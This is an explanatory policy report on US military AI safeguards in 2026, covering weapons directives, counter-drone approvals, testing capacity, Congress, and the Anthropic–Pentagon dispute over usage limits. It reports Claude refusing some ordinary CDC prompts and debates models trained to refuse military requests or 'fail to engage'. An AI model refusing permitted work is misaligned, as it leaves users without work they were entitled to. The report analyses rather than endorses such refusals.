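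NSPM-11 gives few details about what should change. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and must fit the memorandum's broader policy of faster adoption. A new version could keep the human-judgment standard but weaken the safeguards considerably, for instance by exempting more weapons from senior review or letting more officials grant waivers. It could also strengthen them by covering targeting software. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year, which could keep it current with the technology but would also give each defence secretary regular chances to loosen it.

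### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September, a debatable case of weakening safeguards, applies the preference for speed to individual reviews. It requires officials to treat a delay in approving a counter-drone weapon as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). This corrects a real imbalance, because officials may have to answer for an accident if they approve a risky weapon but may never hear about the attack it would have stopped if they block it.

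The memorandum also directs officials to issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, so that troops can use a system while others finish the paperwork, according to ExecutiveGov. If an official hasn't replied within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the defence secretary's office. A reviewer who still has questions about a weapon therefore has a strong reason to grant interim approval anyway.

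The ten-day limit on legal reviews is somewhat flexible. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that reviews will "generally" take ten days from when lawyers have the necessary information. It also says that the memorandum does not authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety. A lawyer facing an unfamiliar weapon could presumably ask for more information or more time.

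These shorter reviews matter more because Directive 3000.09 exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review. A supervised weapon that protects a base by shooting down drones, for example, does not need that review even if it selects its own targets. Testing, the safety review and the legal review are then the main checks before troops receive it. If three senior officials also had to examine the weapon, they would be more likely to notice a rushed legal review.

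Hegseth's corrected copy, dated 5 November, changed who handles the legal work. The September version had a deputy general counsel coordinate legal support and help with a "fielding review", but the corrected version removed both references. Vincent found that lawyers now send their completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. Officials must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

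The Pentagon didn't explain the correction. It may have been purely administrative, and the general counsel's office still receives the reviews. But the reviews now pass through an adviser who works for the organisation responsible for getting these weapons into use quickly. Removing the line about a fielding review from the memorandum doesn't cancel the legal review that Directive 3000.09 requires before fielding.

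The memorandum mainly concerns bases and other sites in the United States, where a mistake is more likely to endanger a civilian aircraft than to start a war. The risk of escalation would grow if the Pentagon used the same approval process for weapons near a foreign border, where aircraft might belong to another country's air force.

### A new command and a new safeguard

The same approach may spread beyond counter-drone weapons. On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project's leaders will try out a new way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. They issued a further memo with near-term deadlines two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets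 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The testing duties in Directive 3000.09 apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon, so they will still cover the new process unless someone changes or waives them.

The Pentagon has also added safeguards. Since 8 September, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that are critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used to write or test the code. These rules could prevent an AI coding tool from introducing a fault into a weapon's controls. They do not address cases where a targeting model misidentifies a vehicle even though its code works as designed.

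### Before and after

In the table, "kept" means that a rule's public text remains, whether or not people follow it. "Now" means early December 2026. Entries based on Directive 3000.09 assume no unpublished update has replaced the 2023 version.

| Safeguard | Rule before 2025 | Rule now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over weapons | Designs must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Same wording; update due in September 2026 | Kept, as far as is known |
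| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Approval before development and again before fielding, with exemptions and a waiver | Same wording; a new board can waive non-statutory requirements | Kept in text; effect of the board unknown |
| Weapons testing | Realistic tests, repeated after significant changes | Same wording, alongside orders to speed up fielding | Kept in text; effect in practice unknown |
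| AI estimates of civilian casualties | Prohibited without rigorous testing and trained oversight | General testing duty in NSPM-11 | Specific rule removed; replacement unknown |
| High-impact AI outside weapons | Risk assessment, realistic tests, training and monitoring before use | General duties in NSPM-11; detailed policy due in September 2026 | Detailed rules removed; replacement unknown |
| Warning on intelligence based solely on AI | Required | No equivalent in NSPM-11 | Removed; replacement unknown |
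| Human role in nuclear decisions | NSM-25's framework prohibited removing it | Framework rescinded; other nuclear policies are separate | Removed from this framework |
| Suppliers' limits on military use | Suppliers could negotiate them | Pentagon policy requires "any lawful use" terms | Weakened |
| Legal review of counter-drone weapons | Required before fielding | Still required, generally within ten days | Weakened if complex cases get too little time |
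| Safety review of counter-drone weapons | Services could repeat one another's reviews | No repeat for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk | Weakened, perhaps with little loss of safety |

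## Who checks that the safeguards are followed?

Several of the rules in that table still exist on paper, but their effect depends on the people who check whether anyone follows them. Engineers and military test units examine a system before troops receive it, and lawyers review it. An independent Pentagon office oversees tests of the most important weapons, but Hegseth cut that office by about half in 2025. Congress and the GAO look at some programmes afterwards. Congress has so far asked mainly for notices and reports.

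### What testing a military AI system involves

In developmental testing, which comes first, engineers test whether the system meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions. They might measure how often a drone's software recognises a certain type of tank at two kilometres, or check whether the drone turns back when an operator orders it to.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system as they would in war, with bad weather, jamming and an opposing force that tries to fool it. Software that did well in the laboratory can fail here because an operator misreads the display or the enemy has covered a tank with a net.

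The legal review depends on these test results, because a lawyer can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them. Once troops have the system, somebody has to record its errors, look for patterns and decide whether to restrict or withdraw it.

Rare failures are the hardest to find. Suppose officials want to be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements. They need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, because a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that many without one (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). If testers see one mistake, they need about 4,700 trials in total. Few programmes can afford thousands of live firings, so testers rely heavily on simulation, which covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

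### Why an approved system needs testing again

Those 3,000 trials covered one version of the software in one set of conditions. Retraining a model to recognise a new tank can also change how it classifies buses, so testers can't assume that a fault lies only in the part the developer meant to change.

An AI system's performance can also get worse without anyone changing the system. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes the GAO's warning that forces must continuously monitor fielded AI in case new data harm its performance. GAO analysts give the example of software for detecting submarines, which has to learn from many labelled images of different submarines. If an adversary launches a new type, software that officials have already approved may miss it.

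Moving a system to a new place can have the same effect. Imagine software that flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones:

| | Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| City | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |

An officer who learned to trust the software at the front would be wrong to trust it in the city, where about two in three of the vehicles it flags are civilian. The result could be even worse in practice, because the software's error rates would probably also change with the surroundings.

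Testers can avoid starting over with each new version by keeping a library of recorded scenes, running the version through it overnight, and saving live trials for the most dangerous tasks. This would make the Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release less worrying. But somebody has to build the library first and keep adding scenes as the battlefield changes.

### Ten projects under review

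GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives a rare public view of how Pentagon teams handle these duties. Ten parts of the department, including the Army, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO compared the projects with the Pentagon's six 2021 tenets for responsible AI.

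| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six teams had identified some; four had not |
| Project requirements | Four officials said theirs were not aligned with the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Bodies to oversee AI | Nine organisations had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven organisations had taken steps to set them up |

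Almost any system that picks out targets carries some risk. The six teams that identified risks may therefore have looked harder than teams that reported none, and they aren't necessarily the ones to worry about.

The answers about requirements, the written list of what a developer must deliver, are more troubling, though accounts of them differ. KJZZ reported that four officials said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* makes the stronger claim that no requirements matched them. Officials can fairly easily correct a list that falls short on one point. But if the list contains nothing about monitoring, the developer has no duty to build the tools for it, and adding them later usually costs more.

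Some teams also lacked the means to follow the tenets. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the review, the Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much targeting work presumably takes place. The Air Force said proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms. If testers don't know what data a model was trained on, they have to guess which conditions are new to it.

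The officials answered between June and August 2025, about five months before Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become "AI-first". Their answers therefore describe how well teams followed the tenets before the pressure for speed increased, and can't show how his strategy affected testing.

### What a sample of ten can show

Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. The GAO looked at ten, which weren't a random sample, and cautioned against generalising from them. Even if the sample had been random, three officials who didn't know about monitoring would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), or between 25 and nearly 250 of the 378 projects.

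Finding no serious faults would not have been very reassuring either. If one project in 20 had a serious fault, a random sample of ten projects would include no faulty ones about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

The review is still evidence of a problem. Some of the projects may have been at an early stage, but four years after the Pentagon first encouraged monitoring, three officials were unsure about it. The people who answered were involved in the projects and had little reason to make them look worse than they were.

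### A small office with two aims

The Responsible AI Division, which helps teach the tenets, had filled only three of its 10 posts by February. If those three people divided their time equally among 378 projects, each project would get about two working days a year. The services carry out most of the work themselves, so the division isn't expected to inspect every project. But it is supposed to provide the services with expertise, and officials told the GAO that more access to expertise would help.

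A council that brings together responsible-AI staff from different services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials from four organisations had problems they thought colleagues could have helped with. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026.

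Deregulation can't explain all of this. The council stopped meeting before Trump took office, and officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The staff shortage is more clearly linked to recent decisions. In August 2025 the Pentagon had the chief digital and AI officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring that followed.

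The division also has two aims that can conflict. Officials told the GAO that its task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". These aims often fit together, because troops are more likely to use well-tested software. They conflict when a test finds a fault in a system that commanders want soon. The division is then in a weak position to argue for delay, because it has only three people and sits under an under secretary responsible for removing barriers.

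The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, though eight days was too little time to expect much. The GAO can only make recommendations, so it asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One was to define which organisations handle AI collaboration. The other was to make somebody responsible for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce and to set a timetable for doing so.

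### Fewer independent testers

The Responsible AI Division advises, but the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has legal power. Congress created the post in 1983 because it doubted the armed services would judge their own weapons strictly. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, and a major weapon programme can't normally go into full production until the director has reported on realistic tests.

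On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. In his memo, he cited an internal review that had found work that was redundant, non-essential or not required by statute, and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The independent office probably duplicates some work, since each service has its own operational testers. But cutting the office leaves more of the judgment to people who work for the service, which has a strong interest in seeing a weapon pass after spending years and billions of dollars on it. It also leaves fewer specialists to learn how AI fails while the number of AI projects grows.

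More testers would not have solved everything, because independent testers can find a problem and tell Congress about it, but somebody else has to fix it. Testers found the Patriot's classification fault before the 2003 shootdowns, and nobody corrected it. The production rule also suits large programmes better than AI, because a cheap drone or a software licence may be too small to trigger it.

### Civilian-harm staff and the Minab school

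Other specialists check what weapons do to civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Its staff of about 30 studied past strikes, trained commanders and passed on lessons. In early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the center, in keeping with Hegseth's wish for more lethal forces and looser rules of engagement.

Congress required such a centre in the authorisation act for fiscal 2023, so Hegseth can't abolish it by memo, but he can still move its staff elsewhere.

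These specialists matter for AI because a targeting system can perform well in tests and then repeat an error in the data people give it. A strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, shows how serious such an error can be. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. According to press reports that March, a preliminary US military inquiry attributed the strike to American forces and found that officers had relied on outdated intelligence that still showed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base.

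Those findings do not establish that AI chose or misidentified the school. US forces used Maven heavily on the first day of the war, but this doesn't show that it played a part in this strike. There is also no proof that a larger civilian-harm staff would have prevented the strike, although checking whether a listed military site has become a school is the kind of work such staff do.

Software could make this type of error more or less common. A system that ranked targets from the old list would have ranked the school too, and more quickly. One that compared the list with recent satellite images might have detected a playground. Testing only how well software recognises naval buildings would not show which kind of system the Pentagon had bought.

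### Testing by the units that use the weapons

Project Agincourt, which is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command, would move more of the checking to the front line. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth calls the new model "warfighting acquisition". Operators and companies would work together in fast cycles, so a unit could try a drone on Monday, tell the company what went wrong and have a new version by Friday. Units near the front would also get more of the money and make more of the decisions.

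Hegseth says the lesson of Ukraine is the ability to adapt rather than any one type of drone. He has a point, because when an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, the results of a year-long test are out of date by the time they arrive. Soldiers also notice problems that engineers overlook, such as a button they can't press with gloves on. GAO analysts have also criticised Pentagon test policies for not fully adopting practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout development.

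Military units are a weak check on their own drones, partly because they don't see every failure. Soldiers quickly notice when a drone fails to hit anything, but they may never learn that the truck it destroyed was carrying refugees. A unit under attack will also reasonably accept a drone that sometimes strays over a border if it stops tanks, even though the risk of a wider war falls on everyone else.

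Local versions also make rare failures harder to find. Suppose 50 units each test a drone 20 times without a dangerous failure. If they all use the same software, they have 1,000 trials and can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If each unit uses its own adapted version, each version has only 20 trials, and the units can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 14%. The command could keep much of the speed and still learn from all the trials if units changed only the parts they needed to and sent their results to one independent team.

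Neither Hegseth's announcement nor the project's memo of 30 November identifies who would check that the safeguards are followed. The memo, which Vincent obtained, sets dates of 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's acquisition powers and 7 January for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command. The directive's testing requirements would still apply, but a command that buys, tests and uses its own drones would have few outsiders to enforce them.

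### What Congress already requires

Congress sets defence policy mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. Apart from provisions on nuclear weapons, recent acts have mostly required the Pentagon to tell Congress what it is doing:

- The act for fiscal 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.
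- The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The act for fiscal 2026 requires notice when officials waive the directive's senior review. It also tells the Pentagon to form a team that will develop a common method for assessing AI models.

The first of these applies to the missing update to the directive. If Hegseth signed the update by his deadline of 3 September, the committees should have been told by early October, even if the public was not. But because the notice comes after the change, Congress can object to it but has no chance to stop it beforehand.

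Reports help only if members of Congress act on them. Representative Don Bacon, a retiring Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber and innovation policy, complained in 2025 that the Pentagon has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". On 21 September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies were putting fast adoption ahead of effective governance.

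### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next authorisation act could go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text.

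None of this was law by mid-November. Members still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), which called the outcome uncertain. The main disputes were over total defence spending and possible new military action against Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Tim Kaine, a senator on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the bill and defence spending at the same time. A dispute over spending could therefore delay the AI provisions.

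Support in one committee is also a poor guide to the final text. Both chambers' versions would make it easier for the services to repair their own equipment, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that the House committee's chairman doubted that major reforms of this kind would survive. If negotiators can drop a provision that both chambers want, an autonomous weapons provision that appears in only one version would be at greater risk.

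If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, members must start again with a new bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as the likely chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He has called for Congress to provide "standards, and rules of the road" for military AI, so the new bill might be stricter.

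Congress will also have some leverage over the Autonomous Warfare Command, because a new combatant command needs legislation. It could make its approval conditional on independent testing. However, according to the November memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't legislate. He may be able to build much of the organisation without new powers, and the more he has built by October 2027, the harder it will be for Congress to insist on conditions.

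### A statute compared with a directive

A statute would make the checks harder to remove, but it would not make them work by itself.

| | Directive | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The defence secretary | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto |
| Who can waive it | Officials whom the directive names, or the secretary | Only officials whom Congress allows to |
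| What can follow a breach | Discipline within the Pentagon | Hearings, loss of funding and, in some cases, a lawsuit |
| How fast it can adapt | Within days | Usually once a year |

If Congress passed a law requiring tests of autonomous weapons, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive that requirement. A later secretary who disliked it would have to persuade Congress to repeal it, usually in public.

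Passing such a law over a president's veto would be difficult, because it takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. By 12 November Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with their independent allies, 55 in the Senate. They would need the votes of up to 35 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators. A provision in the authorisation act is more likely to become law, because a president who vetoes the act also rejects many other things the Pentagon wants.

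A directive has advantages for technical detail because officials can correct a bad rule without waiting for the next bill. If Congress had written a test method for AI into law in 2012, before modern language models existed, testers might still be following it. The more durable arrangement would probably use both. A statute could require realistic tests before fielding and again after major changes, run by people who don't answer to the programme's managers, and a directive could set out the methods.

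The testing office shows what such a statute would need to contain. Hegseth couldn't abolish the director's post, because Congress had created it, but he could remove half the staff. He justified the cut partly by distinguishing duties the law required from those it did not. The law also requires the civilian-protection centre to exist, but leaves it open to similar cuts. To close this gap, Congress could set a minimum number of staff, or bar the Pentagon from spending money to field a weapon until the director has certified the tests. Congress would find a spending ban easier to enforce than a general duty, because it controls the money and officials who spend it unlawfully risk punishment.

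## Can AI companies set limits on military use?

Like Congress, the companies that build AI models can put conditions on the Pentagon, in their case through their terms of sale. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two such conditions, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. An appeals court has so far upheld the exclusion, so suppliers now have much less room to refuse a military use than a year earlier.

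### Three ways to limit a customer

A supplier can write limits on military use into a contract. Most AI companies have a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with the model. A policy can be precise and is very easy to write, but it works only if the customer follows it or the supplier finds out about a breach.

A supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests. The model then refuses them even when nobody is monitoring its use, but it can't always distinguish a forbidden request from a legitimate one. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the CDC's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A similar refusal in an air-defence headquarters could lead to deaths.

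The strongest method is to control access. If the model runs on servers that the supplier manages, the supplier can filter requests, replace the software or cut the customer off. Commanders have the most reason to dislike this method because it gives the supplier that control.

Anthropic relied mostly on its contract to limit military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Pentagon began using in March 2025. After Anthropic delivered the finished model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If an officer had broken the usage policy, Anthropic would probably never have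 known.

### How company policies on weapons changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. The company then dropped the ban on military uses in a shorter version of the policies, but still told customers not to "develop or use weapons". Under the new policy, an army could use ChatGPT for paperwork or cybersecurity.

Google's change went further. Google wrote its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the programme that led to the Maven Smart System. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google published a new version without the list. In it, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely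 accepted principles of international law and human rights, which rules out far less than the list did.

Both companies could change their usage policies in a day, without anyone's approval. A usage policy is voluntary until a customer signs a contract that contains it, and even then the company can offer the next customer different terms.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had also loosened its terms for the Pentagon. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

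In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy later extended this demand to all AI contracts, with the wording "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

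Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He objected to lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

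Only the weapons limit has much to do with escalation, and it was narrow. It did not cover software that proposes targets to a person, as Maven does. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been used in the Minab school strike, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. The terms also allowed cyberattacks, presumably including attacks on an adversary's command networks. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, it could still have used AI in most of the ways that might widen a conflict.

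### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the California court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to use and an essential supplier.

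Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses are beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

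Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The war with Iran began the following day.

The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork on 3 March, based on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to the company's increasingly hostile tone in the press and to its alleged demand for a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.

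If that account is accurate, his complaint was fair. A commander with ten minutes to respond to an alarm can't wait for a company's executives to answer the phone. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, and the Pentagon could have asked to settle the exceptions in advance. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

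### Two laws and two results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in a district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation during the case |
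| 27 August | California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and found the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The California case concerned Section 3252, a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

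Lin gave weight to the change in the government's reasons. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. He dropped that claim in his next declaration a week later, and the government came to rely on the risk of a future version arriving "poisoned". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

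The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. On the First Amendment, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views.

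Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she argued Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalise an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

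The judges also emphasized different facts about Anthropic's control over its models. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, stressed that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that depended on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Both can be true, because Anthropic couldn't access Claude Gov during a battle but could train the next version to refuse. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the majority also relied on earlier refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

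Under Katsas's reasoning, a company that trains its model to refuse a lawful military request can now be considered a supply chain risk, even if it announces the restriction openly. A company that only writes the restriction into its contract faces less legal risk, but the restriction is easier to ignore.

The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

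Winning in court would clear Anthropic's name and reopen its business with defence contractors, but it would not restore the two limits. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her injunction never required it to use Claude. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In September the Pentagon said that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven.

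The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. Lin asked why the government would seek such work from a company it considered an intolerable risk.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban. It has published only some of the contract's clauses. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The published clauses are more qualified than these red lines.

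| Subject | Published term | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| General use | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", in line with established safety and oversight protocols | Grants the Pentagon's main demand |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Little, where no rule requires human control |
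| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Little, for the same reason |
| Testing | AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems needs rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | Possibly keeps the 2023 standard if the directive changes |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | More explicit than the first version, but limited to deliberate surveillance |
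| Access | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and has cleared staff involved | Practical control that Anthropic lacked |

The surveillance clause dates from 2 March. The Intercept (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had negotiated stricter terms after widespread criticism that the agreement was vague. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

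OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's limit. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so an autonomous weapon that officials approved under the directive could comply with the clause. Anthropic's terms would have prohibited Claude from running the same weapon if it was lethal.

OpenAI answers that running its models in the cloud rules out their use in fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on board. This is convincing for a drone whose communications are jammed, but less so for a weapon with a working data link or for headquarters software that assigns targets to a hundred drones. The company says its filters and staff would provide further protection, but outsiders can't check how either works on a classified network.

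OpenAI also says that the contract ties its limits to today's laws and policies, so a later change would not loosen them. The published text supports this only in part. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 by date, while the sentence on weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle which version applies. If they don't, a new version of the directive could change what OpenAI has agreed to.

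OpenAI conceded more on paper than Anthropic was willing to, but it can update its filters while the Pentagon is using the model, and it says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. The Pentagon thus let OpenAI keep more ability to interrupt service than Anthropic ever had with Claude Gov. This makes it hard to believe that fear of a shutdown was the main reason for blacklisting Anthropic. Officials might reply that a supplier that has accepted all lawful uses has less reason to interrupt them.

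OpenAI itself opposed the designation. It told the government so and asked for the same contract terms to be available to every AI company.

### Who should decide?

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its model fails. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from "how these particular models behave" and not from second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A developer sees thousands of failures during training that never appear in a product description, so an officer could easily miss a weakness like GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines in the wargames.

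But a developer doesn't know the battlefield, and Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A developer's knowledge of its model is a better reason to restrict a use until the model passes a suitable test than to ban it permanently. A contract could name the test, let the Pentagon run it and lift the restriction if the model passed. This would address Amodei's worry about reliability without giving a company a say in military policy. It would not address his objection to surveillance, which was that the technology might work too well.

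His other argument was that the law lags behind. An "any lawful use" term protects people only as well as the law does, and no American statute bans autonomous weapons. Most of the detailed limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the defence secretary can rewrite. A supplier who accepts the term therefore largely accepts whatever rules the Pentagon sets for itself.

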